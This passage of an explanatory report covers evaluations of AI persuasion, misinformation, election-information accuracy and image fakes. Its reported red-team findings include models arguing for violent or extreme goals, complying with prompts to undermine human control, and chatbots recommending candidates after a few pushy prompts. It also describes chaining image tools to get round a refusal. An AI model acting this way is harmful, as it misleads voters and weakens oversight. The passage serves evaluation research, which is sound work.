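Kappa was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 53% of the time. On the most harmful topics, agreement was 77% and kappa was 0.55. The judge could not grade how hard a model was trying: when the researchers asked it to use a 100-level scale, it was right at most about 2% of the time. The evaluation therefore records only whether there was an attempt.

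The 2025 results exposed a gap in GPT-4o's safeguards. The model refused all 100 direct requests for help with the most harmful acts, but tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. The table shows both sets of results for the most harmful category.

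| Model | Share of extreme topics on which it tried to persuade |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | Close to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly eliminated the behaviour on these topics, which shows that developers can do it. However, their models still complied with 80% to 85% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control. Gemini 3 Pro was worse than its predecessor, at least on the low reasoning setting. Its rate was still 75% after the researchers removed two lines from the prompt, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

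Rates for successive Gemini Pro versions rose and fell with no clear trend, so a result for one release does not reliably predict the next. A low rate also depends on the safeguards staying in place. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove them, it attempted persuasion on at least 93% of topics in every harmful subcategory.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro. The two projects don't conflict, because one counted manipulative tactics used for ordinary goals and the other counted any argument for a terrible goal. King says Google tests topics such as terrorism and child safety separately.

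It's less clear whether Gemini 3 Pro was also better than its predecessor at changing minds. Google's safety report for the model found no evidence that it was. Kowal and colleagues object that the estimated odds of flipping a belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the error bars were too wide to be conclusive. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more effective. The larger 2026 study doesn't resolve this, since it tested only the newer model. The question matters to Google because it has set a threshold for harmful manipulation (see the section on release decisions and law).

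The evaluation also tests only one route to harm, in which whoever writes the system prompt tells the model to persuade. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, is studying another, in which users bring their own grievances to a chatbot. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation's Elevate benchmark tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalizing such users.

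### Why a simulated user can't stand in for a person

Kowal and colleagues did not report whether the simulated user said it had changed its mind, because they doubted that a language model's stated belief is good evidence of a human's. GPT-4o has no commitment to non-violence that an argument could weaken. It produces text that fits its assigned role, and its training makes it agreeable in ways that a real opponent might not be.

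Even measured rates of attempts depend somewhat on who plays the user. When Kowal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the user instead of GPT-4o, the refusal rate of GPT-4o as persuader fell from 28% to 19% on the most harmful topics. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy test with simulated participants as well as real people. With simulated participants, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

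For the topics that matter most here, researchers can't calibrate a simulation by running the same conversations with people, because that would mean trying to radicalize someone. The closest human evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, but their participants were unsure about the theories, which probably made them easier to persuade than a firm opponent of violence would be.

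Those experiments also show why counting attempts doesn't measure effect. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, even though arguing for a theory under that instruction still counts as an attempt. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories, and a model that refuses can't persuade anyone in that conversation. But an attempt rate of 90% doesn't show whether the model would persuade many people, a few or none.

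## Measuring false and misleading answers

A chatbot can mislead people without being told to. The persuasion experiments graded claims from models instructed to win an argument, but most people just ask a question and hope the answer is right. Ordinary answers go wrong in three main ways, and the US midterm elections of November 2026 provided examples of all three.

- *Invention.* The model makes up a fact. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report that Anthropic's Claude listed a US Senate race in Wyoming between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.
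- *Repetition.* The model passes on someone else's falsehood. ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district, and Schaul and Duncan traced the mistake to a small voter-guide website whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop".
- *Misleading truth.* Each statement may be accurate, but a poor source or an omission leaves a false impression. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR, which asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan House race cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looks like a local newspaper but had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

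Marking an answer only as wrong doesn't show whether the model invented a false claim or repeated an existing one. The difference matters to developers because a model trained to decline questions it can't answer may stop inventing claims but still repeat false ones from unreliable websites. Auditors therefore use questions put to a model without web access, which mostly catch invented claims, and questions built around known false claims, which catch repeated ones. To find answers that are true but misleading, someone has to check the sources and look for what the answer left out.

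### Questions with one right answer

An audit puts a fixed set of questions to a model and grades the answers against a reference. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that the 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, are drawn from academic and industry sources, and were written by a language model.

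If a model gets *C* questions correct, gets *W* wrong and declines *D*, then

**accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *D*)**

**hallucination rate = *W* / (*W* + *D*)**

The hallucination rate measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. It leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not the share of answers that are false.

In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Its late October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

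Suppose a model with a 59% rate is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of the other 40, it answers about 24 wrongly and declines to answer 16. About 29% of the 84 answers it gives are therefore false.

A model can achieve a low rate by declining often, and one that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. If a model with a 4% rate gets only 20 of 100 questions right, it answers about three wrongly and declines 77. It rarely misinforms anyone, but it isn't much use either. Readers therefore need Argon's accuracy as well as its 4% rate to judge how useful it is.

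The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 36, for a rate of 40%. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions the first model declined. It still gets 24 wrong but declines only 16, so the rate rises to 60%.

The firm's main score, the Omniscience Index, avoids both problems by subtracting wrong answers from right ones:

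**index = 100 × (*C* − *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *D*)**

The improved model's score rises from 16 to 36, and a model that declines every question scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right changes the total by *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. Many other tests don't penalize wrong answers, which Artificial Analysis (2025) says encourages models to attempt every question. A threshold of one half is still low for some questions, such as those about drug doses.

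When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and the lowest hallucination rate of any model was 17%. A rate of 4% is therefore a large improvement on the best earlier model. The questions are deliberately hard, though, and the rates don't measure how often everyday answers are false.

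Most chatbots can also search the web now, which should reduce made-up answers but doesn't stop them from guessing. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that tools with live search often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer.

### What news audits count as a fault

News questions rarely have a one-word answer, so auditors need people to grade the answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated opinion from fact. An answer counted as significantly faulty if it had a serious problem on at least one of these criteria.

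By that standard, 45% of answers failed. Some 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had serious inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant faults in 76% of its answers, followed by Copilot (37%), ChatGPT (36%) and Perplexity (30%).

Most of Gemini's failures were in sourcing, where 72% of its answers had serious problems such as missing or incorrect attribution. A missing link makes an answer harder to check but doesn't make it untrue, so the overall figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Gemini's answers were false. The graders worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants summarize and compete with, which gives them relevant expertise and a stake in the result. The tests date from mid-2025, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

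A larger audit from May 2026, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, covers 3,136 prompts and 12,542 graded answers from four chatbots, and reports that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error. Graders therefore marked at least 54% of the election answers as flawed only for bias or sources.

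Combined rates like these grow with the number of criteria. If three independent faults each affect 30% of answers, then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, have at least one. The accuracy figure is easier to defend than the bias figure. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) argues that Americans on the left and right disagree so much about basic facts that no chatbot could give neutral answers that satisfied everyone. A grader would likewise struggle to rate partisan lean in a way that satisfied everyone.

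### Feeding a chatbot known falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. In its 2025 audit of chatbots from ten companies, NewsGuard found that the chatbots answered every prompt and repeated the falsehood 35% of the time. A year earlier, they had repeated it 18% of the time and refused to answer 31% of prompts. Counting only the prompts they answered, the failure rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so much of the overall increase came from chatbots that had stopped refusing.

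The wording of the prompts matters at least as much. NewsGuard asks some neutral questions, some leading questions that assume a false claim is true, and some questions in the role of a malign actor who wants help spreading it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the last two types as tests of the conditions where the stakes are highest. Those conditions are reasonable to test, but averaging the results combines misinforming an honest user with assisting a propagandist. A chatbot that failed on 10% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malign ones would also score 35%, although an honest user asking a neutral question would get a false answer only one time in ten.

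NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026 without the malign prompts. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions, and on average they debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time.

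An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A more lenient grader might have given it partial credit.

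Thirty answers per chatbot are too few to rank the chatbots. If one chatbot debunks 75% of the claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 90%, and it should be wider because each pair of questions concerns the same claim. The 2026 result also doesn't show an improvement on NewsGuard's 35%, since the claims, the chatbots and the mix of prompts all changed.

Chatbots do much better on old falsehoods. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models leading questions about American elections. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, reports that 91% of the English answers refuted the false premise and about 1% supported it. Claims about non-citizens voting have circulated for years and fact-checkers have answered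 them many times, so a chatbot can find more corrections for them than for a new claim. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, supports this explanation. It found that AI tools gave more inaccurate information when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Election rules are a good subject for an audit because answers can usually be checked against an official source and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, plus leading questions, and asked them all in English and Spanish. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a much larger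 project by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which took its questions from popular Google searches. Schaul and Duncan of *The Washington Post* asked for voter guides for addresses in every US county.

| Audit | Chatbots | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | 2 | 497 | Factual errors in 8.2% (ChatGPT) and 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, early 2026 | 2 | 402 | No factual errors |
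| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 6 | 2,400, including leading questions | English voter questions: 12% outdated or inaccurate, another 16% incomplete |
| Gardner, October 2026 | 7 | A sample from a project with 151,872 | Voting logistics: 13.9% outdated or inaccurate, 5.9% likely to mislead a voter |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | 6 | More than 3,000 voter guides | 48% named no congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one |

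The perfect score in early 2026 is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because partway through the round Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which contain no statements to mark wrong. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its drop from 8.2% to zero is better evidence, although the questions and the choice of states had also changed.

When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. Even if every name it listed was correct, a voter could read the answer without learning that their preferred candidate was running. Checking only whether each statement was true would not have caught these omissions.

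De la Fuente and colleagues graded answers for both accuracy and completeness. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English voter questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, and the other four models to between 61% and 66%. These figures probably overstate the national problem, because the researchers chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where a chatbot is most likely to find outdated rules. They asked each question only once, although a model can answer the same question differently on another try.

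In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. Greenwood mistakenly reports 55% as the share of Spanish answers that were inaccurate or incomplete, which was actually 45%. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Gardner also reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit compared answers from that interface with those from the website and found them similar. De la Fuente and colleagues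 acknowledge the same limitation for five of their six models.

Refusals can be misreported as errors, as happened with the *Post* audit. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, described the 48% of guides that named no district as "a nearly 48-percent error rate". Out of 100 guides, 48 named no district, about 11 named the wrong one and about 41 named the right one. The error rate is 22% among guides that named a district and 11% among all guides. The AA-Omniscience formula gives a hallucination rate of about 19%.

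All three figures are correct, and they suit different purposes. A voter who has been given a district needs the 22% figure, while the 11% figure is better for estimating how many people who ask will be given a wrong one. The choice of figure also affects how the tools rank. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity named a wrong district least often, but Schaul and Duncan attribute this to these tools rarely naming any district.

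### Advice on whom to vote for

An auditor can check whether a chatbot follows a rule against recommending candidates, even though nobody can grade a recommendation as true or false. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of five chatbots with three invented New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, which included telling them that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, but none gave one to the independent.

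The test is good evidence that the refusals are easy to get around, but much weaker evidence of how often people receive such advice. OpenAI complained that the questions deliberately sought a particular response, and Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one September week. But a voter who sincerely wants a recommendation might well press as hard as the reporters did.

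### Partisan sites that look like local news

The Kalamazoo Beacon is a "pink slime" site, journalists' term for a partisan website that poses as an independent local news outlet. In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico Magazine* of how chatbots use these sites. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results. Seven chatbots gave 24 answers each, and 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

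The analysts based their questions on recent coverage by 12 of these sites. The audit therefore shows what happens when a voter asks about a subject that a pink-slime site has written about, which other outlets may have barely covered. It doesn't show that half of all election answers rely on these sites. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the left-leaning sites also published far more. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells labels for unreliable news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

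Gardner reports what sounds like a much lower figure. In response to questions based on attacks against candidates, partisan outlets made up 8.3% of citations. But this is a share of citations, while NewsGuard's figure is a share of answers. The chatbots in Gardner's project cited about ten sources per answer. If the partisan citations were scattered at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

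**1 − (1 − 0.083)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 58%**

In practice they probably cluster in fewer answers, and "partisan outlets" is a different category from pink slime. Still, the two studies conflict less than the gap between 8% and 48% suggests.

An answer that cites a bad source may still be accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the kinds of sources a model cited and its accuracy on voting questions. A partisan site can report a candidate's housing plan correctly while leaving out the opponent's. The harm would then be that readers wrongly think the coverage is independent, which nobody can detect by checking facts alone. None of these audits measured whether readers formed that impression. A later section covers how well users notice errors.

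### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

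Later experiments support the result. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the model's instructions and found that the effect depended largely on facts and evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect didn't depend on people knowing they were talking to an AI. Both papers share authors with the original, so they are not fully independent replications.

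The 2026 experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed that the same ability works in the other direction. In all these studies, the researchers chose which side the model argued, whereas someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a rumour gets whichever answer the model happens to produce.

The NPR test suggests a rough answer. Suppose 100 people ask about a new false claim, and chatbots debunk it for 75 and repeat it to 25. If both kinds of answer are equally persuasive, the corrections outnumber the new errors by three to one. Repeating the claim would have to shift people's beliefs three times as much as debunking it to cancel the benefit. The real balance may be somewhat better, since the test's failures include muddled answers that contained a warning, but it may be worse among people who already believe the claim and ask leading questions.

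A fair comparison also has to include what people would otherwise have used. NPR ran the same questions through ordinary search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search results. But the AI summaries above those results failed more often, and States United reports that 60% of American adults read them.

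## Assessing generated images and video

A false claim can also arrive as a picture. To judge how much harm an image or video tool might do, an assessor has to answer four questions:

1. Will the tool make the misleading image when someone asks for it?
2. Can people tell that the image is generated?
3. Do they believe what it shows?
4. Does it change their views?

Four questions need separate answers: whether a tool will produce a fake, whether the fake looks real, whether people believe what it shows, and whether it changes their behaviour. A tool may produce a fake government order on request, but with text too garbled to fool anyone. People may mistake a generated photograph for a real one and still doubt the event because they distrust the account that posted it. Someone may believe that a politician made an embarrassing remark and still vote for that politician.

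### Asking for a fake

Testers prompt the tool to show false news scenes or real people in invented situations, then grade the results. The tool may make the full image (*F*), make a weakened version (*P*) or refuse (*R*).

**refusal rate = *R* / (*F* + *P* + *R*)**

Suppose a tool fulfils 60 of 100 requests, produces weakened images for 25 and refuses 15. Its refusal rate is 15%, but its safeguards fail in either 60% or 85% of cases, depending on whether the tester counts the weakened images as failures.

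When an image tool leaves out the misleading part of a requested scene, it can be easy to add that part with another tool. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. The testers asked Runway, an image and video tool, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, and Runway showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots.

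Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, collected 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organizations and requested images of each in ten formats, including a newspaper page, an official document, a phone alert and a documentary photograph. GPT-5.4 scored each image from 1 to 5 for how fully it expressed the claim, and only a 5 counted as a success.

| Tool | Complete fakes, all formats | Newspaper page | Documentary photo | Claims the model called false when asked |
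|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 89% | 94% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 77% | 92% | 24% | 100% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 73% | 64% | 23% | 46% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 56% | 33% | 18% | 100% |

Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give a refusal rate, because the remainder includes incomplete images. GPT-Image-2's documentary photos averaged 3.99 out of 5, so many of the incomplete ones still conveyed much of the claim.

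Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates for documentary photos to stronger safeguards. Difficulty may also play a part, since a photograph without a headline can hardly express a false claim about, say, the unemployment rate. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Grok produced documentary photos expressing three-quarters of the same claims.

The Google figures also look less precise than the others. Nine of Nano Banana 2's ten unrounded format scores are multiples of 1.25%, as we would expect with 80 images per format rather than 1,000. If there were only 80, the 95% interval for its documentary photos is about 9% to 26%, which includes OpenAI's result.

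The models from OpenAI and Google identified every claim as false when asked, but still illustrated most of them. Ye and colleagues therefore had each tool check the claim before drawing it. With that step, Nano Banana 2 failed to complete the fake in 93% of attempts and GPT-Image-2 in 76%, but Grok in only 36%. A check can't help much if the model can't identify the claim as false. It might also block satire, but the benchmark can't measure how often because it leaves out fictional scenarios.

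### Why results for the same company differ

In October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but it now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI, by contrast, produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

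Yet NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, published the same month, reports that OpenAI's new image generator made false images of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In December, NewsGuard added that the generator readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers.

These results are compatible because the Brennan Center asked for scenes of election fraud and NewsGuard for disparaging images of candidates, and a safeguard for one kind of request may not cover the other. The front pages also fit the results from Ye and colleagues, in which GPT-Image-2 completed 92% of newspaper pages and 24% of documentary photos. A single score for "election fakes" would hide these differences.

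Tests of OpenAI's video tool Sora showed a similar contrast in 2025. The Tow Center at Columbia University asked six tools to show 15 public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT allowed about half the figures and Sora was highly restricted. But *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that Sora 2 made videos promoting 16 of the 20 false claims it was tested on. Restrictions on showing famous people do little to prevent videos that can promote a false claim without them.

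Older tests give some idea of the trend. In August 2024, Grok produced false images for 16 of NewsGuard's 20 prompts, Midjourney for nine and OpenAI's DALL-E for two. Earlier that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, and that Midjourney did so in 65%.

The rate for OpenAI's tools therefore rose from two in 20 to 16 in 20 in little over a year. The prompts and the medium changed, and samples of 20 are small (the 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%). But the increase is too large to be due to chance, and OpenAI had also loosened its restrictions on images in 2025.

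### Telling generated images from photographs

The second question needs human judges, so researchers usually show people a mix of photographs and generated images and ask which are which. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who played Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz (*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*). The players were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best on human portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

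Accuracy in other studies ranges from near chance to fairly good. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified a difficult set of real photographs and carefully chosen Midjourney images, and got 54% right. Their accuracy barely improved when they tried again. Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test* (2025) describes an experiment in which people classified about 83% of images correctly and did better the longer they looked.

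The choice of images probably explains much of the gap, since Pavão picked hard ones. Viewing time may matter too. Pavão's participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, which is quick for a test but probably longer than most people spend on a picture in a feed. The researchers had also told these people to look for fakes. Recognition could well be worse in ordinary use, where people have to notice for themselves that a picture might be fake.

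Images from newer generators also seem harder to spot. Das finds in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. In the Microsoft quiz, however, players did worst on images from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, and missed 55% of them, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues argue that the look of an image depends on the model's training data, not on the type of model.

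All of this concerns still images. A video gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake, such as an object that vanishes between frames, but its movement and sound may also make it more convincing. Recognition rates for photographs are therefore a poor guide to those for video.

### Catching fakes without raising false alarms

An assessor needs two rates to measure how well people recognise generated images: the share of generated images that people call generated (true detections) and the share of real images that they call generated (false alarms). The first rate isn't enough on its own, because someone who calls every image generated will detect all the generated ones. Someone who can't tell the difference will have the same rate for both, whether that rate is high or low.

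In *MiRAGeNews* (2024), people judged news items made up of an image and a caption. They recognized 97% of the real items but only 45.8% of the generated ones, so they missed more than half the fakes even though the two rates average 71.4%. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people recognized 66.9% of real photographs and 55.8% of generated images. They caught more fakes than the people in *MiRAGeNews*, but they also mistook 33.1% of real photographs for generated ones, compared with 3% of real items in *MiRAGeNews*.

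Most pictures that people see are presumably still real, so false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in a test with equal numbers of real and generated ones. The table applies the rates from both studies to 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are generated.

| Who is judging | Fakes caught | Real pictures called fake | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who calls everything fake | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 5% |
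| People with the *Seeing is not always believing* rates | 28 of 50 | 314 of 950 | 8% |
| People with the *MiRAGeNews* rates | 23 of 50 | 29 of 950 | 45% |

The second group catches five more fakes than the third, but wrongly rejects nearly 300 more real pictures. A campaign that only teaches people to be suspicious could raise the detection rate while leaving them worse informed. A later section covers doubt about genuine footage.

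Good training can make people less likely to reject real images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements, some before and some after a 30-minute course. The course raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from real images, which they recognized 14.2 points more often. If the test had equal numbers of real and generated images, their detection of generated images rose by only about 4 points.

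Larger gains are possible for faces. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that teaching people which visual cues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some participants in the same Australian National University study reached near-perfect accuracy. The method is promising for fake profile pictures, but it doesn't help with images that contain no faces, such as a flooded street or a forged memo, and developers may remove the cues from later models.

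### What an image adds to a false claim

Ye and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how closely generated images resembled authentic ones, and GPT-Image-2's images scored well. The ratings show that the images look convincing, but not whether people believe the claims in them. Ye and colleagues didn't ask participants about the claims, and they leave effects on belief to future work.

To measure what a picture adds to a claim, researchers have to randomly assign people to see the claim with or without the picture. The fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon doesn't provide that measurement, because nobody knows how many people would have believed a text-only report from the same accounts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) nevertheless treats the photograph as proof that such images can fool people and move markets.

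The basic experiment predates image generators. In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people short claims, such as that a celebrity was alive, either alone or beside a photograph that proved nothing. People were more likely to call a claim true when it came with a photograph. A generated image may therefore make a false claim more believable even if it contains no apparent evidence, and perhaps even if the viewer knows it is only an illustration.

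*The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 7,609 Americans were randomly assigned to watch a political clip, read a detailed transcript of it or see neither. People who watched the video were more likely to believe that the event had happened than those who read the transcript, but video had a much smaller advantage over text in changing attitudes or what people intended to do. This is the clearest evidence for assessing the third and fourth questions separately.

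*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2021) tested whether people believed fabricated scandals about a politician. Nearly half of the participants believed a scandal after watching a fake video, but about as many believed it when they got the same story as audio or text.

All three studies predate today's tools, and their results may not carry over equally well. The deepfake experiment is the most out of date, because viewers may have noticed flaws that a current generator wouldn't leave. The comparison of video and transcripts should hold up better, because its clips weren't faked with AI and so had no generator flaws. If real footage is barely more persuasive than its own transcript, a perfect imitation of footage probably won't be much more persuasive either.

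That applies only to people who have already seen the message. An image may also get a false claim shared more widely or noticed by people who would have scrolled past a paragraph.

### How provenance marks work

If people can't reliably recognize generated images by looking, software might do it for them by reading a provenance mark, a watermark or signed record that shows where a piece of media came from. The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. The process has four steps:

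1. The image tool writes a short record of which software made the file and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image data.
3. It signs the record and hash with a private key that only the tool's maker holds, and attaches the result to the file.
4. Another program recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the maker's public key. If both match, the record is genuine and the image hasn't changed since the tool signed it.

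A watermark is part of the image itself. In a simple version, the tool uses a secret key to choose +1 or −1 for each pixel, multiplies this pattern by a small strength *a* and adds it to the pixel's brightness. A detector with the same key then calculates

**score = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>) / *n***

where *w* is the pattern, *x* is each pixel's brightness relative to the image's average and *n* is the number of pixels. In an unmarked image, the pluses and minuses roughly cancel and the score is close to zero. In a marked image, it is close to *a*.

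Suppose an image has a million pixels whose brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, has a standard deviation of 50. Chance moves the score by about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. A mark with a strength of 1 is invisible but scores 20 times that amount. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the mark still scores ten times the chance variation, provided the detector can realign the pattern. Newer systems use neural networks trained to add the mark and to detect it after common changes such as compression.

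| What happens to the image | Signed record | Embedded watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost, because the new file has no record | Usually survives |
| A website strips attached data on upload | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone makes a small edit | No longer matches, unless the editing tool signs a new record | Usually survives |
| Another model redraws the image | Lost, unless that tool signs a new record | May disappear |
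| The original tool adds no mark | Never present | Never present |

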